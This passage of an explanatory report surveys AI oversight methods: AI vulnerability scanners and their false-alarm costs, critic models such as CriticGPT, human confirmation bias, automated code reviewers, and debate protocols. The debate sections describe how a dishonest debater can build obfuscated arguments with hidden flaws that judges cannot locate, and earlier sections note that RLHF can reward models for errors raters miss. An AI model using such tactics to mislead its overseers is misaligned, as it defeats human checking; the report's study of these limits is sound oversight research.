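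The more important test used code whose flaws nobody had listed. AISLE scanned about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with help from coding assistants. Some were real, including a bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and was preparing to fix. The security team was also investigating a memory flaw that appeared to be 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost under $100.

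These results show that cheap models can discover flaws, but they give little idea of how many the scanner missed. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL. He also lists no test of the scanner on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which best distinguished the models from one another.

An independent researcher, clearbluejar, reported less favorable results in *System Over Model, Tested* after running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Mythos had found. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the model, 30 findings passed the scanner's review. The researcher read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw Mythos had found. Gemma had dismissed that flaw on the basis of a safety check that the code doesn't contain.

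That miss turned out to be bad luck, as Gemma found the flaw in all 17 of clearbluejar's further runs on the same file. The false alarms were the more lasting problem. Having the same model check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate test, this extra step kept the known flaw in five out of five runs. However, clearbluejar doesn't say whether the one real defect was among the five remaining findings.

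Critics of AISLE reply that recognizing a known flaw is not the same as discovering a new one. Semgrep argues that finding a known flaw means little unless one also knows how many false reports the tester had to read first. AISLE's kernel scan partly addresses this criticism, because it found flaws that nobody had reported. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings turned out to be false.

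The companies all have a commercial interest in the dispute. AISLE and Semgrep sell security products, and each concluded that the kind of system it builds makes the difference. Anthropic sells access to the models.

### What a small false-alarm rate costs

Suppose five of a program's 10,000 functions contain flaws. A model reads every function, catches 90% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions.

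true reports = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false reports = 9,995 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Fewer than 1% of the reports are correct. If a person needs half an hour to check each one, it takes about 250 hours to review them all and find four or five flaws. Yet this model would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.925.

Catching every flaw would add only half a true report on average. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,200 sound functions for half of the reports to be correct. A filter as selective as clearbluejar's, which removed five sixths of the findings, would still leave more than 80 false reports.

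AISLE's 12 false alarms in 18 runs came from corrected code, which looks almost exactly like the flawed version and so is harder to judge than most sound code. That rate shouldn't be used in this calculation without adjustment. The 30 findings from about 50 files, of which one was real, are probably a better guide to what a reviewer would face.

The calculation also assumes that a person has to check every report, but a machine can check reports of some flaws. The flaws in Anthropic's account are mostly memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A tool called AddressSanitizer can detect this while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all proved real. With a test like that, most false reports use up computing time rather than a reviewer's attention. An overseer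 checking a research plan or a physics derivation usually has no equivalent test.

### Models that rank where to look

Ranking is another way to cope with false alarms. The model ranks functions without having to label any of them flawed, and the reviewer reads as far down the list as time allows. Anthropic ranked files this way, using ratings from 1 to 5.

In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small model can find software flaws. The model has about 4 billion parameters and produces scores instead of text. It scored a flawed function higher than an unrelated sound one 73% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, when the flawed function was compared with its own corrected version.

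As a detector with a fixed cut-off, the model flagged 15% of flawed functions and 6% of sound ones. In the program with 10,000 functions, that would mean about 600 false reports and, on average, less than one correct report. De Wachter and colleagues therefore used its scores mainly to decide what to read first.

They tested the ranking on 75 publicly known flaws, restoring each project to its state just before the fix. Simple pattern-matching programs selected suspicious functions, and the model ranked those functions. A flawed function reached the top 25 in 16 projects, compared with about 11 expected with a random order.

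Of the 75 flaws, 57 never reached the model, so better judgement could not have recovered them. The pattern-matching programs flagged the right function in only 29 of the 75 projects, and limits on the number of candidates per project reduced that to 18. The model placed 16 of those 18 in the top 25.

The same system searched more than 4,000 projects, and stronger models and people then checked the candidates and confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. In the lists that contained confirmed flaws, the model's order put 7.5 times as many of those flaws in the top ten as a random order would have. De Wachter and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound, because their reviewers started at the top of each list and so were more likely to confirm flaws there. The advantage of about 1.4 times on known flaws is the fairer measure.

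### Telling the model more

AISLE and Semgrep varied the amount of code a model had to read. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) always gave models the full codebase and varied the description of the flaw. The benchmark has 40 real flaws for which organizations had paid rewards. The AI agent received no information about the flaw at the lowest level of help. It received the general category of weakness at the second level, also the title of the original report at the third, and the whole report at the fourth. To succeed, it had to demonstrate the flaw on a running copy of the software.

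OpenAI's Codex CLI agent, running the o3 model, succeeded on 12.5% of the flaws with no information and 47.5% with the full report. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 5% to 67.5%. These models are now well out of date, so the gap is more informative than the scores. The gap slightly overstates the benefit of the report, because agents with the full report also received a program that checked whether they had succeeded.

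Telling the eight agents only the category of a flaw nearly doubled the total rewards for the flaws they found, from $9,700 with no information to $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 categories, and Zhang and colleagues suggest giving agents one category at a time as a possible way to use more computing power. An overseer could try this without knowing anything about the flaw, though each extra search would add false alarms.

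Finding a flaw remains hard when its category is the only clue. In the later *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models a category of weakness and a whole software project, and asked which files contained the flaw. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of named files that were flawed with the share of flawed files that the model named. The best system scored 0.229 out of a possible 1. On 38.4% of the 500 tasks, no model located the flaw. Models that were good at finding flawed files could still name files after developers had fixed the flaw.

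These scores may understate what the models can do. Each model could use only 15 commands to explore a project, and some of the projects are very large. The scoring also treated only the files that the developers changed in their fix as correct, so a model that found another real flaw of the same kind would have lost points for it.

Even with the right file, models often report the wrong flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* describes 54 attempts by three models to find six flaws associated with Mythos. The models submitted 53 candidate flaws, but only six matched the target. In a second round of checking, the same models sometimes confirmed candidates that did not match. Some of those could be real, unfixed flaws, since the study counted only matches with the known ones.

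GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, but no model found the OpenBSD flaw in nine attempts. The study reports results for "Claude Opus 4.7", but the model identifier it lists is dated May 2025 and belongs to the much older Claude Opus 4. That model's single success in 18 attempts is therefore little evidence of how well Anthropic's 2026 models perform.

### What later models have found

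Later systems have made undirected discovery look much less exceptional, and its price has fallen. In *Code-Augur* (2026), an agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had originally reported. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39. This was a single experiment on a known flaw, so the price excludes any searches that might have found nothing.

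De Wachter and colleagues cite a November 2026 report in which OpenAI described a search of the Linux kernel by a model specialized in security. In one run, the model confirmed 948 flaws that could give a user more privileges than they should have, and wrote a fix for each. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. Nobody had given the model a list of the flaws' locations, so the claim that AI can only recognize flaws that people have already found is no longer plausible.

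But a count of new flaws doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the search missed. The model found nearly all such flaws in the kernel if there were 1,000 of them, but fewer than one in ten if there were 10,000. Tests on known flaws do give a catch rate, but Carlini and colleagues warn that a model may just recognize a published flaw from its training data. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws have been public since the spring of 2026, so a newer model that passed Semgrep's whole-file test might have been trained on the answer.

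## Models trained to point out flaws to human raters

When a scanner reports a possible flaw in a program, checking the report is usually much easier than searching the program from scratch. Some researchers have tried to use this difference for oversight. They train a critic, a model that describes flaws in another model's output, and show its comments to a human rater, who then only has to check whether the flaws it points out are real.

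In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they rated highly. If these raters regularly miss a type of flaw, training can reward the model for producing it.

A critic model searches for errors in place of the human, but it can miss some. If the rater relies entirely on the critic, the chance of catching an error is the chance that the critic reports it multiplied by the chance that the rater accepts the report. The chances of attending to an error and detecting it multiply in the same way for a single checker. If the critic reports 60% of errors and the rater accepts 90% of the true reports, together they catch 54%, and a perfect rater would raise this only to 60%. The rater also has to reject any flaws the critic has invented.

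### Finding more flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of the idea at OpenAI. Raters were asked to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of stories and articles. In half of the conditions, they also saw eight critiques from a model trained on human-written critiques. Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

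Raters who see eight complaints may accept some bad ones, so a longer list of flaws is weak evidence by itself. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they planted in each. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, each with a standard error of five percentage points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the raters' critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra critiques were about as accurate as the others.

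Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. Most of the additional flaws they found across all the summaries were minor, but some were more serious. The task was also fairly easy and took people up to about ten minutes, so a critic could save them little time.

### When a model detects a flaw but cannot describe it

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their models could tell that an answer was bad without being able to explain why, so they compared three ways of using the same model:

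1. **Generation.** The model writes an answer, and the researchers measure its average quality.
2. **Discrimination.** The model writes two answers and estimates how likely each one is to contain a flaw. The researchers keep the one that looks better.
3. **Critique.** The model writes a critique of each of the two answers. A human judges how serious each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

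If discrimination selects better answers than critique, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques do not convey. Saunders and colleagues found this gap for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but critique did better than discrimination for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries was about the same size in small and large models, so larger models did not seem better at explaining what they could detect.

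Of the four tasks within checking, these models sometimes noticed an error without locating or explaining it. A human given only a low score for an answer still has to search all of it for the error. But the gap between noticing errors and locating or explaining them may partly reflect clues unrelated to particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognize a careless writer's style and predict that the summary is poor.

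Later evidence points the other way. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained models to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Asking for a specific flaw can therefore reveal errors that an overall verdict misses, and neither method gives a reliable upper limit on what a model can detect.

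### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

The critic in that study was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. Its training began with people damaging code on purpose:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it during a review.
2. To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
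3. The same contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, and recorded whether each one caught the planted bug and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The planted bugs made the critiques much easier to judge. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when nobody had identified a bug in advance, and agreed more when they had a description of one. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests. The people who trained CriticGPT therefore mostly worked on code in which they already knew where an error was.

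CriticGPT also used a search procedure when it wrote a critique. The program forced the model to quote a passage of the code and then comment on it. It generated four possible continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and forced another quotation. After four rounds, it had 28 critiques to choose from and picked the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

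Raising the length bonus produces critiques that cover more of the code and catch more bugs but also include more invented problems. At the usual setting, a critique contained about four comments. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process at each setting.

### Results with and without a human partner

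Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with planted bugs to human critiques more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

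The advantage was smaller on natural errors, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a rater had previously noticed. On these errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and preferred critiques by a human working with CriticGPT to those by a human alone in 60%. These figures are too close to show whether adding a human made CriticGPT's critiques better or worse overall.

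Teams of a human contractor and CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than humans working alone. The contractors started with CriticGPT's comments filled in. They mostly filtered these comments, keeping or deleting them more often than adding their own, and the teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged as suspicious.

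In a less publicized experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming competition problem was correct, without running the code. Automated tests had already established the answer. Showing the contractors a critique of each solution did not significantly improve their choices.

This experiment used an early critic without the search procedure. McAleese and colleagues also had to generate many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each. They suspect this imbalance explains the failure. If so, the problem is serious for oversight, because a model trained to satisfy raters also gets many chances to produce errors that look right.

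### Planted errors, natural errors and unknown errors

Researchers know where planted bugs are, but these bugs may not resemble the errors an overseer most needs to find. McAleese and colleagues report that their planted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. As a result, CriticGPT without the search procedure tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques of natural errors could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

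The natural errors have a different bias. They were in the test because a rater had already found them, so errors that people usually miss had little chance of being included. Good results on both sets therefore don't show how well a critic finds errors that nobody has noticed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) comes closer to testing this in code review, using real bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the change became part of the program, while others had escaped review and were found only later. Each AI reviewer received the original change and the surrounding project, but was not told that there was a bug.

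The best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its five most important comments for 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those they had missed. A test using only the caught bugs would therefore have overstated its performance on missed bugs by about 15 percentage points. Even 64.2% may be too high for unknown bugs in general, since someone eventually found all of the bugs tested here.

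Still, catching nearly two thirds of the bugs that escaped human review is impressive, and the catch rate across both groups rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Claude Opus 5 in about five months. This supports the view that errors are hard to find partly because of weaknesses in particular models that later models overcome.

The task gives the reviewer some direction, because the bug is connected to a known change, typically of about 190 lines. The scoring also ignores false alarms. A reviewer gets full credit if one of its top five comments describes the known bug, whatever the other four describe.

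### When the human writes the critique

The roles can also be reversed, with a person finding the errors and a model fixing them. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to produce detailed descriptions of video clips. A model drafts a description, and a trained annotator writes a critique that states what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then revises the description. If the result is still wrong, the annotator improves the critique and the model tries again.

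This resembles the backtracking experiments, where models could often fix a mistake once someone had shown them where it was. It suits video because models write fluently but make confident mistakes about what is on the screen, while a person can watch a short clip in full. The annotators also had help deciding where to look, because before the model wrote its draft, people had labelled a long list of visual features that are easy to miss, such as slight camera shake or a change of focus.

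Cen and colleagues tested how much critique quality mattered. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro create versions of the human critiques that were each damaged in one way, trained a small video model on each version, and compared the models on three tasks. The scores for writing descriptions and critiques measure how closely the wording matches a reference text. The middle column shows how often the model picked the better of two descriptions; random guessing would score 50%.

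| Critiques used for training | Writing descriptions | Choosing the better description | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human critiques, checked by a second person | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human critiques before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Suggested fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| A needed correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| A false point inserted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
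| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

False points did the most harm on all three tasks. They lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the better description by 42.7 percentage points, to slightly below guessing. Leaving out a correction lowered it by 33.2 points, and removing the suggested fix lowered it by 22.6. The ranking is only a rough guide, because there is no common scale for checking that the three kinds of damage were equally severe. The scores also measure what a new model learned from the critiques, and do not directly show how much worse the repaired descriptions became.

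The second human check also made a large difference, raising the middle score from 73.1% to 89.8% by correcting the annotators' critiques, even though these annotators were the best 3% of more than 600 applicants and had a month of paid training. Having a person locate the errors can work very well, but here it required skilled people, a checklist and a second reviewer, on material that a person could examine completely.

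### Whether people can confirm a critique

The original proposal assumes that people can tell a good critique from a bad one. That is harder when a critique reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a critic might correctly call a program faulty but point to a line that works.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a group of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. The datasets contain long solutions that experts have checked, either confirming that a solution is sound or identifying what is wrong with it. Researchers can therefore test whether a model that rejects a solution has found the real error.

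In one of the programming tests, the checker reads a program and an argument about whether the program is correct. The argument reaches the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and the checker has to explain the flaw. The best model's explanation matched an expert's in 40.1% of cases. Human experts matched one another in only 26.4%, so the task may be hard partly because several explanations are reasonable. But a rater who has to confirm a critic's explanation faces much the same task, and these results suggest that even experts can find it hard.

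In another study, models missed some errors they were able to recognize. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69.1% of flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 could also see a correct solution, its description of the first error matched the experts' in 78.5%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

### An experiment on confirmation bias

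People may also fail to confirm or reject a claim because they already trust the model that made it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelance workers, who each answered 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery or Lojban.

The participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4, designed to help them check its argument. Everyone then revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the original question online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

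Participants who received the extra guidance were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, and none of the three main comparisons showed a significant difference. A secondary analysis suggested that the guidance slightly reduced how much people improved. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants in both groups would have done about as well by always accepting its answer.

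On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as evidence that it was right. The research was somewhat useful, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but it did not reliably expose the errors.

Poor guidance was part of the problem. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for the research questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Much of the guidance was bad because GPT-4 was directing people's attention without having located its own mistakes.

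Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam-question results from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people working with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and their own unaided scores. On those questions, participants who talked to the assistant for longer were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. That would raise their scores even if they caught none of the assistant's errors.

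Harder questions might also lead to longer conversations, so this pattern does not prove that people were deferring. The pattern did not appear in the questions about a long story, where nobody could have known the answer beforehand. This criticism therefore applies less to the long-story result, which most resembles a search for the relevant passage.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested. Most of their participants were not experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A better critic might direct people to the right evidence more often, but a more accurate model would also give people more reason to trust it when it is wrong.

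### How an account of the checking affects AI overseers

AI models increasingly do the confirming too. The answer they judge often comes with a procedural trace, which is another model's account of the steps it took. The trace might describe a comparison of every option with the user's requirements, whether or not the model made one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such accounts make AI overseers too trusting. Five models judged restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements and a few customer reviews. In half of the cases, the recommended restaurant violated one requirement. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied only the trace, from none to a detailed account falsely stating that the violated requirement had been checked.

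The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail, and nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant violated. But false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. Chen and colleagues describe this as a change in the overseers' threshold for rejecting work, because their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones stayed about the same.

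The effect varied greatly between models. With the most detailed trace, Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%. It was about as confident in these wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting the errors. Two Claude Opus models changed much less, and their changes were not statistically significant.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, the overseers stopped giving this reason, and Qwen's false alarm rate with the most detailed trace fell from 96% to 65%. False alarms still increased with more detailed traces in three of the five models.

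These overseers had very little searching to do. There were only 19 recommendation tasks, and the review that revealed the error was always among the few on the screen. The experiment is good evidence that a persuasive account does not necessarily make models ignore evidence in front of them, but it did not test whether they would find errors they had to look for.

### Automated reviewers at AI companies

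AI companies now use critics in their everyday work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer, which checks every proposed change to the company's code. CriticGPT influenced its design, but the newer reviewer can also read the whole project and run the code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

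OpenAI deliberately accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each reported finding to have a high value according to this formula:

value = (chance it is correct × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that checking a finding takes 15 minutes and a false alarm disrupts work for another 15. If a real bug would waste two hours, the finding is worth reporting when it is at least 22% likely to be correct. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the finding must be at least 86% likely to be correct. A team worried about rare but disastrous errors should therefore accept many more false alarms than a team that mainly wants to work quickly.

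When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. For code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure is 46%. Trębacz and colleagues have so far seen no sign that the reviewer is much less effective on work by the same underlying model, but they found that giving it less time to think hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

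Anthropic reviews code changes with a team of AI agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A typical review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A human still decides whether to approve the change.

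In one case, the system worked as the original proposal intended. It warned that a routine-looking one-line change would have stopped a service from verifying its users. Anthropic describes the problem as easy to miss while reading but obvious once pointed out, and the engineer said they would not have found it alone.

Meta goes further for changes it considers low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a model that can allow these changes into the company's code without human review if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Some other safeguard then has to catch any error the model misses.

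The companies' figures mostly measure how people respond to comments, not how many errors the reviewer catches. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that an author can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without fixing the problem. An engineer who ignores a mistaken comment may also never mark it as incorrect, so Anthropic's 1% probably underestimates the rate of false alarms.

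OpenAI tests its reviewer on known bugs, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes only problems people had already identified. They also report that fewer changes now need a later bug fix. This would be better evidence, because later fixes include bugs that the original review missed, but they give no figures.

Independent tests suggest that results on public code may overstate how well AI reviewers work on companies' own software. On 800 review tasks from private projects at one large company, the AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse than on open-source projects. Yang and colleagues trace part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can confirm only by understanding other parts of the project. They also cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. With this help, the developers found more minor problems but no more of the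 serious ones, and they saved no time.

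## Debate when the honest side cannot locate the flaw

A critic's report can be wrong too, and the human who reads it may not be able to tell. One response is to have the critic and the model that wrote the answer reply to each other until their disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

In the simplest version of debate, two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

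### How a debate narrows the search

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but the first debater, Alice, says 173. Alice has to split her count in two, and says there are 97 primes below 512 and 76 from 512 to 1,023. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. The second debater, Bob, says the error is in the upper half, so Alice splits that half again. After ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

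The judge does not need to know where Alice's error is, because Bob leads the judge to it. In the attention-times-detection formula, Bob raises the judge's attention, a(i), to 1. Ten splits are enough to reach the error in an argument of about 1,000 steps, and twenty in an argument of a million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work in code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step that relies on a software library, and the remaining question is which version of the library the company is running. A person can look that up without reading the change.

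Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, debate with perfect play would let a judge who can do only quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that would take astronomically long to solve directly. They also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier, acting as the judge, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

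But at every split, Bob has to know which half contains the error. The theoretical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work this out.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

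At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions and using ambiguous language. Researchers responded by making debaters break their arguments into explicit claims and by adding a form of cross-examination that exposed changes of meaning. These rules helped, but a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't find, even though the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

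As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an argument with a hard-to-find flaw for every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. At the early splits of the argument, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim. They give no figures for how often the tactic won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their debates are good evidence that people can construct these arguments, but weak evidence of how common such arguments would be.

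Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe from formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some statement A that neither side knows to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose the dishonest debater defends a false claim F with two claims, A and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the "if" claim is false. If A is false, the "if" claim counts as true in logic because its condition is false, so A is the only false claim. The honest debater knows that one of the two is false but doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

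If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge can check only one step, an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it by halving the argument ten times. A debater who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. Even 1,000 separate debates would give him only a 63% chance of reaching the flaw at least once.

Finding a correct step also gives the judge almost no evidence that the argument is sound. Every step in a sound argument is correct, and so are 99.9% of the steps in this flawed one. A judge who starts out 50% confident in the argument should be about 50.03% confident after finding one correct step.

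The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Two of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims when less than half of each was written out. To side with the honest debater on one of the small claims at the end, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

People can be certain that an error exists without being able to find it. A quick test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains one. To point to the right range every time, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method lets an ordinary computer do that efficiently. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater might win this debate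 by explaining that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, but they had no such explanation for the physics arguments.

In "Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem", Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw if there were one. Such an argument must be fairly short, or so robust that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

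### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that allows an honest debater to win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge, so they can no longer save work by examining only a small part of it.

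Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the shortcut and changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her claim into a few parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another. He doesn't have to say which part is false.
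4. Alice chooses the part to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim that the human can judge directly.

At that last claim, Alice's payoff is:

payoff = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The human judges the truth to be 1 or 0. In earlier rounds, the formula instead uses an outcome drawn from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of parts, which exposes any contradictions between his estimates. Alice also gets a small payoff at the start if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first estimate, and throughout the game Bob loses whatever she gains.

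In the original game, Bob had to find an error in Alice's argument. Here Alice has to find one in Bob's probabilities. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each part is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. His estimates are therefore consistent with the whole claim being false. If the human can judge the parts, Alice might pick one blindly and say that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets:

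0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can't profit from hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it either.

But Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument. Alice would know that all ten parts were true, but could show only that Bob was wrong by 0.1 on each, although he was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for honest arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. In the formal definition, an argument is ρ-stable if:

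chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part's answer is changed from the true one. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the proof certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4, regardless of the number of studies.

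### What the theorem guarantees

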